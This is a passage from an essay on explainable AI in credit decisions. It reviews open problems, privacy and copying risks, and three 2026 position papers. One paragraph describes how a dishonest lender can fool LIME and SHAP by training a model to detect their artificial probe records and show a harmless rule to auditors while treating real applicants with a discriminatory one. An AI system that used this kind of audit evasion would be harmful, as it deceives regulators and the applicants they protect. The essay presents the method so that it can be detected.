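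To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference δ between two groups of loan officers, an experiment needs roughly 16σ²/δ² officers in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores. If σ is 6 percentage points, as in the beer experiment, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 144 officers per group. Few lenders can spare that many, which helps explain why researchers turn to crowd workers.

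In the second experiment, volunteers who have recently applied for credit would receive a refusal based on a fictional version of their own file. Half of the files would contain a mistake like the transposed digits in Anne's salary. Each volunteer would get one of four letters: a standard refusal, a list of feature scores, a counterfactual explanation, or a plain copy of the record the network used. The researchers would count how many people found the mistake and how many disputed a correct file. If 20 per cent found the mistake with one letter and 30 per cent with another, about 300 people per letter would be enough to detect the difference. If the plain copy worked as well as the counterfactual, the lender could help people like Anne without explaining its network.

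## The problems the reviews left open and where they stand

Experiments like these would help measure how well people understand an explanation, which Guidotti and colleagues listed as an open problem in 2018. They knew of no work that had seriously tried to measure this. They also found no agreement on what an explanation is, and noted that researchers always assumed they knew every feature a model used. Two of their open questions were about new uses for explanations. Recommender systems, which suggest things such as films or products, ought to give reasons for their suggestions, and a computer might be able to learn from explanations instead of past cases.

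Gilpin and colleagues complained that nobody had standardized explanations or assessed them systematically. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues asked for shared concepts, general metrics and ways to make deep learning easier to understand. They also wanted research on how explanations affect a model's confidentiality and security.

| Open problem | Who named it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an explanation is | Guidotti and colleagues, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Disputed, with three rival diagnoses in 2026 alone |
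| How to evaluate explanations | Gilpin and colleagues, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Many tests, which can give opposite results |
| How well people understand them | Guidotti and colleagues | Experiments exist, but no common measure |
| Features the user never sees | Guidotti and colleagues | European law gives people access to their data; the technical problem remains |
| Recommender systems | Guidotti and colleagues | Some work combines explanations with control by the user |
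| Learning from explanations | Guidotti and colleagues | Users can correct some models through their explanations |
| Deep learning | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, Gilpin and colleagues | Partial accounts of what happens inside a network |
| Confidentiality and privacy | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | European regulators and courts weigh the interests in each case |
| Security | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Attacks on LIME and SHAP exist |

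For recommenders, Guidotti and colleagues pointed to a system that reasons from past cases and can explain its procedure and its suggestions. Later researchers paid more attention to what users can do with explanations. Citing work on news recommenders, Moshkovitz and colleagues say that explanations can frustrate people who have no control, and that people may be unable to exercise meaningful control without explanations.

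Guidotti and colleagues gave one early example of learning from explanations, a program that learned to play a Mario Bros game from explanations instead of records of earlier games. Karimi recommends a newer approach, explanatory interactive learning, in which people improve a model by correcting its explanations. A loan officer who saw that the network counted a blank income field against applicants could mark this as a mistake, and the next round of training would use the correction. About 18 per cent of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed claimed to study interactive explanations of some kind.

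### Measuring whether people understand

Comprehensibility is usually estimated by size, but size doesn't account for the reader's expertise or available time. It can even rank models wrongly, because experts may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model to a small one. Size is also hard to measure for some explanations. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that one can count the parameters that a simplification removes from a model, but that a chart or a paragraph of text has no such count.

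To test understanding, the lender could show people one of its surrogate trees and ask them to predict the network's decisions. Suppose applicants with one minute get 80 per cent right with the 4-question tree and 65 per cent with the 300-question tree, while regulators with an afternoon get 83 and 94 per cent. The short tree is easier for the applicants and the long one is more informative for the regulators, so a single score for each tree would mislead one group or the other. The lender would have to report each score with the audience and the time limit.

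The experiments with apartment prices came close to this, but the participants were all crowd workers, so the results don't show how an expert would understand a longer model. Asking people whether they understand is no substitute. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones.

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a compromise in which researchers keep easily computed measures such as length, but treat each as a hypothesis to test with people on a specific task. If applicants found more mistakes in their records when the letter was shorter, for example, the lender could use length to compare further letters for that purpose. This approach would require more experiments than researchers now run. Only 11 per cent of the papers in their count claimed a user study, and 4 per cent claimed to simulate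 one. In 2025, the share was about a fifth at two other conferences, one on computer vision and one on language.

### Features that the applicant never sees

A lender may match each application with a record it buys from a data broker. Suppose its model starts each applicant at 0.80, then subtracts 0.10 for each missed payment and 0.30 if the broker has flagged the applicant. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. An applicant with one missed payment and a flag scores 0.40.

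A consumer group that knows only the application form could vary her missed payments and run the model again. It would correctly tell her that the lender would have approved her without the missed payment. It would not discover that the flag had counted against her three times as much, because the lender adds the flag to every version of her application. A surrogate tree fitted to the forms could be worse. If most flagged people live in one district, the group might conclude from the tree that the district was the reason.

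The group might notice that somebody with an identical form had scored 0.70. This would show that the model used something besides the form, but not what it was. Guidotti and colleagues suggest, as a starting point for research, a framework by Lakkaraju and colleagues for evaluating predictions when past decisions depended on unrecorded features, such as a remark in an interview that might have led a loan officer to approve someone. But the framework evaluates predictions, so it would not by itself explain a refusal.

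The GDPR's right of access should cover the flag, so the law is more useful there than any of these techniques. Access helps less when the feature is in the data but nobody can see it. Afroogh and colleagues describe a model that responds to invisible artifacts in medical images, while the saliency map leads radiologists to think the model has found diseased tissue. Having the image doesn't help them, because they don't know what to look for.

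### Explaining a model without giving it away

The conflict between explanation and secrecy is easiest to see in a linear model. A model with 20 features has 20 weights and a starting value, so a competitor who sees only the scores must work out 21 unknown numbers. Each application gives one equation, so 21 suitably varied applications are enough to copy the model exactly. If the lender also supplies a gradient, which for a linear model is the list of weights, one application is enough.

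A counterfactual explanation reveals less. It identifies a record on the boundary between approval and refusal, and 20 sufficiently different ones determine the whole boundary. A neural network takes far more work to copy, but the lender still has to decide how many explanations one person can request.

Explanations can also expose the people in the training data. If a lender publishes a decision tree trained on old loans, and only one past borrower fits a certain branch, anyone who recognises him can see whether he repaid. Requiring at least 50 borrowers on every branch would protect him, but the tree would then have no specific rule for unusual applicants, who may most need an explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues raise the question of privacy particularly for data fusion, which combines data from several sources. For example, a bank employee who reads that an applicant's phone bills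 counted against her learns something from the phone company's records that the employee may have no right to know.

Security has a similar conflict. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues expect interpretability to make models more robust by showing which small changes would alter a prediction. The same information would be useful to an attacker, and Afroogh and colleagues concede that XAI may help malicious users discover new exploits.

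The owner of the model can cheat too. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on fooling LIME and SHAP. One way to fool them is to exploit the artificial records these methods rely on, many of which look unlike any real application. A dishonest lender could train its model to recognise such records and apply a harmless rule to them and a discriminatory rule to real people. LIME would then describe the harmless rule. A regulator would have a better chance of catching the lender by testing the model with invented applications that could pass for real ones.

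No technique in these works removes the conflict between explanation and secrecy. The Court of Justice leaves the decision about disclosure to a regulator or judge, which avoids a choice between full disclosure and none but does not stop a competitor from collecting ordinary explanations one at a time.

### XAI questions as causal questions

The missing definition is the oldest of these problems, and philosophers have not solved it either. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues observe that no general theory of explanation has survived criticism. In 2026, three position papers (articles that defend a view) tried to identify what had gone wrong.

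Karimi, whose paper appeared in March, thinks that a correct answer exists and that researchers have mostly neglected to look for it. In his view, an explanation is accurate and complete if it agrees with the true causal model of the system. He writes a causal model as:

M = ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩

V is the set of variables that the model accounts for, and U is the set of outside influences on them. For each variable in V, F contains an equation that calculates its value from its direct causes and the relevant outside influences. P(U) gives the probabilities of the outside influences.

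An example with savings accounts shows why causes matter. Suppose that having a savings account has no effect on repayment, and that half of all borrowers are careful with money. Of the careful borrowers, 80 per cent have an account and 4 per cent default. Of the others, 20 per cent have an account and 16 per cent default.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | How many borrowers with an account default? | 6.4 per cent, against 13.6 per cent of those without |
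| Interventional | How many would default if the lender gave everyone an account? | 10 per cent, the same as now |
| Counterfactual | Would this borrower, who defaulted without an account, have repaid with one? | No |

A network trained on these records could correctly learn that account holders default less. An explanation that mentioned the account would be true of the network but bad advice. It would also go out of date if a bank gave everyone a free account, because having one would no longer distinguish careful borrowers from the rest. Karimi argues that changes in circumstances usually alter one causal mechanism and leave the others intact, so explanations based on causes should last longer.

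He divides XAI into six questions. The first two are what explains the data's distribution and what factors generate the data. The next two are how the model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The last two are why the model made a certain decision and why a different input would have changed it. He then proves that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six, and that any other causal model gets at least one wrong.

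These theorems are weaker than they sound. Karimi defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model, so the true model unsurprisingly gives correct answers. For the second theorem, he assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, which is nearly the conclusion. He denies that this is a tautology and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, an ideal that researchers rarely reach but can try to approach. The comparison is a fair defence of having an ideal, but the proofs give no independent reason to accept his.

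It also matters which system the causal model describes. The lender's network is already a complete causal model of itself, so the lender can find out whether it would approve an applicant with €36,000 by running it. But this doesn't solve the problem of comprehensibility, because such a model has too many parts for a person to follow. Karimi accepts this and wants researchers to group the parts into larger units that people can understand.

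His argument is stronger for questions about the world, such as whether paying off a debt would make someone a safer borrower, but causal models are hardest to obtain for these questions. He says the number of records required grows exponentially with the number of variables, and several causal models may fit the same data however many records there are. Methods for finding causes also usually assume that there are no hidden common causes. If nobody had recorded who was careful, savings accounts might appear to prevent default.

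Karimi therefore proposes that researchers look for concepts that people understand, find the causal relations between them, and let users correct the resulting approximate models. He grants that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns, biases or anomalies.

### Foundations before methods

In a paper published in July, Moshkovitz and colleagues also argue that researchers can't tell whether they are making progress. But they would define explanations by their use, and they do not expect one kind of model to answer every question. Of the 617 papers they analysed, 77 per cent proposed a new method and only 17 per cent a new way to evaluate one. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and its answers matched theirs in 88 per cent of the 25 cases they checked by hand.

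They want researchers to settle what an explanation is for, what properties it needs, how to test it and how people will act on it. For a letter that should help applicants find mistakes, the experiment with planted errors makes the first three fairly clear. The fourth is easy to forget, but the letter does not help Anne if she finds the transposed digits and no one at the lender has the authority to correct them and rerun the network.

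Their survey had 43 respondents. Nine had used only readable models, so the main results cover the other 34. People could choose several answers to each question.

| Question | Answer | 34 who used post-hoc methods | 9 who used only readable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who were the explanations for? | Machine-learning researchers and practitioners | 62% | 56% |
| | Experts in other fields | 50% | 78% |
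| | Non-experts | 29% | 11% |
| What was the goal? | Understanding patterns in data | 59% | 89% |
| | Enhancing trust | 59% | 78% |
| | Finding faults and improving the model | 53% | 56% |
| How did you check correctness? | Comparison with expert knowledge | 44% | 56% |
| | Sanity checks | 38% | 44% |
| | A quantitative metric | 35% | 0% |
| | A user study | 12% | 33% |
| What was difficult? | Checking the quality of explanations | 44% | 33% |
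| | Understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 44% | 33% |
| | Fitting the method into existing work | 38% | 33% |
| | Computing resources or data | 29% | 0% |
| | Choosing the method's parameters | 26% | 33% |
| | Choosing a method | 24% | 11% |
| Did it help? | Significantly | 44% | 78% |

The last row is only weak evidence in favor of readable models, because with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The nine may also have had easier tasks, for which a readable model was available. Of the 34 users of post-hoc methods, 24 worked at universities and six in industry, so the survey is better evidence about researchers than about lenders.

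Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that XAI has no clear measure of success, and they expect new methods to add to the confusion until it does. Deep learning also produced useful methods long before anyone had a theory of why they worked, but they reply that anyone could see when one classifier labelled more images correctly than another. They accept that researchers will keep inventing methods, but want each paper to define its goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal, name a real use, and evaluate the explanations with people in that setting. Conferences would have to reward this work as much as they reward new methods.

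Their favourite example of a good definition is the counterfactual explanation, because its goal is exact. The example also shows that a good definition resolves little on its own, since researchers still have to choose a distance measure and deal with explanations that call for changes nobody can make.

### Giving up on explaining black boxes to users

Afroogh and colleagues had proposed a more drastic solution in February. They criticize only post-hoc explanations meant to give users justified trust in complex models, and compare reforming this kind of XAI to improving the walls of a house with a faulty foundation.

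The paper lists 13 issues. Four are symptoms: explanations don't reliably produce the right amount of trust, they serve developers better than users, they sometimes backfire, and they fail people with little education or digital experience. The paper attributes these to the other nine, which it miscounts as "eight root causes". The nine are two paradoxes, two confusions and five false assumptions.

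The first paradox is that detailed explanations are too hard to understand and simple ones are inaccurate, much as Gilpin and colleagues had said. In the second, Afroogh and colleagues argue that if a surrogate doesn't match the black box completely, a third model has to explain how the two are related, a fourth has to explain the third, and so on without end. This is unconvincing, because the lender can count the mismatches and report which applicants they affect without another model.

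One confusion is between a model's internal workings, its apparent reasoning and its behaviour. Another is between correlation and cause, which Afroogh and colleagues illustrate with suppressor variables. A model may use age only to remove the effect of age from other features. Age then gets a high importance score although it has no relation to default.

The five assumptions are that:

- explaining the algorithm is always necessary or helpful for trust;
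- AI systems reason as people do;
- people and AI both form knowledge largely by computing from data;
- AI can form reliable knowledge without continuing help from experts;
- explanations lead users to the right amount of trust.

The experiments with users give good reason to doubt the first and last. It is less clear that XAI depends on the third or fourth, since someone can use LIME to look for a fault without believing either.

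Afroogh and colleagues' best evidence is about what happens when the AI is wrong. In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, a biased AI with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias, although supporters usually say that explanations are for catching such errors. The study does not show that the explanations caused the drop in accuracy. They also raise a problem that barely existed when the reviews appeared. When several language models work together and choose their own tools, an explanation of one output leaves out most of what happened. A tamper-resistant record of every step would be more useful.

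They propose four directions for research:

- Interactive AI would have experts test and certify a system's outputs, with standard tests, review panels and audits. Users would rely on the certificate, as patients rely on acetaminophen although its mechanism is not fully understood.
- AI epistemology would work out when an AI's output counts as scientific knowledge, what evidence supports it and how to test it.
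- User-sensible AI would adapt systems to particular groups, with professionals such as doctors or child development specialists to guide them.
- Model-centered interpretability would keep tools for studying models, including LIME and SHAP, but as aids for developers that make no claim to explain the world.

The last direction would keep much of XAI under another name. The first is the largest change, and Afroogh and colleagues admit that experts may be biased, cause delays or serve powerful interests. The refused applicant could also learn from a certificate that the network is right about 90 per cent of borrowers, but not whether she is among the other 10 per cent or whether the lender has typed her salary correctly. Her situation differs from that of patients who take acetaminophen because they expect it to help them, since she wants to dispute a decision that somebody else made about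 her.

### Whether useful tools need an agreed definition

All three papers describe a field with too many methods and no accepted way to judge them, and call for people to help correct AI systems instead of just receiving explanations. Their agreement is less impressive because the authors overlap. Karimi also co-wrote the February paper, and Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the July paper, commented on the February one.

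They would still treat a list of feature scores for a refused applicant differently. Karimi would ask what causes the applicant's income and debts to change, and what would follow if they did. Moshkovitz and colleagues would ask what she is supposed to do with the list and test whether she can do it. Afroogh and colleagues would leave the list with the developers, and they doubt that causal methods can fix XAI because the necessary assumptions are hard to meet in deep learning.

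Of the 34 users of post-hoc methods in the July survey, 26 said the methods had helped at least moderately, even without any agreement on what an explanation is. People who use these tools every day might therefore say that none of the open problems matter. This is a good answer for developers, because they can often check the result independently. With the newsgroup classifier, for example, they could remove the misleading words and test it again, so LIME only had to suggest where to look.

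A refused applicant can't retrain the network to check whether the lender's letter was right. She needs to know what the letter claims and what would show it to be false, which is less than a general definition of explanation but more than most feature scores provide. The July proposal fits her case best because it requires this without making the lender model her whole life first. If she wants advice on how to get a loan next year, though, Karimi's question about causes applies again, and no definition can answer it without evidence about what happens to borrowers who change jobs or pay off their debts.
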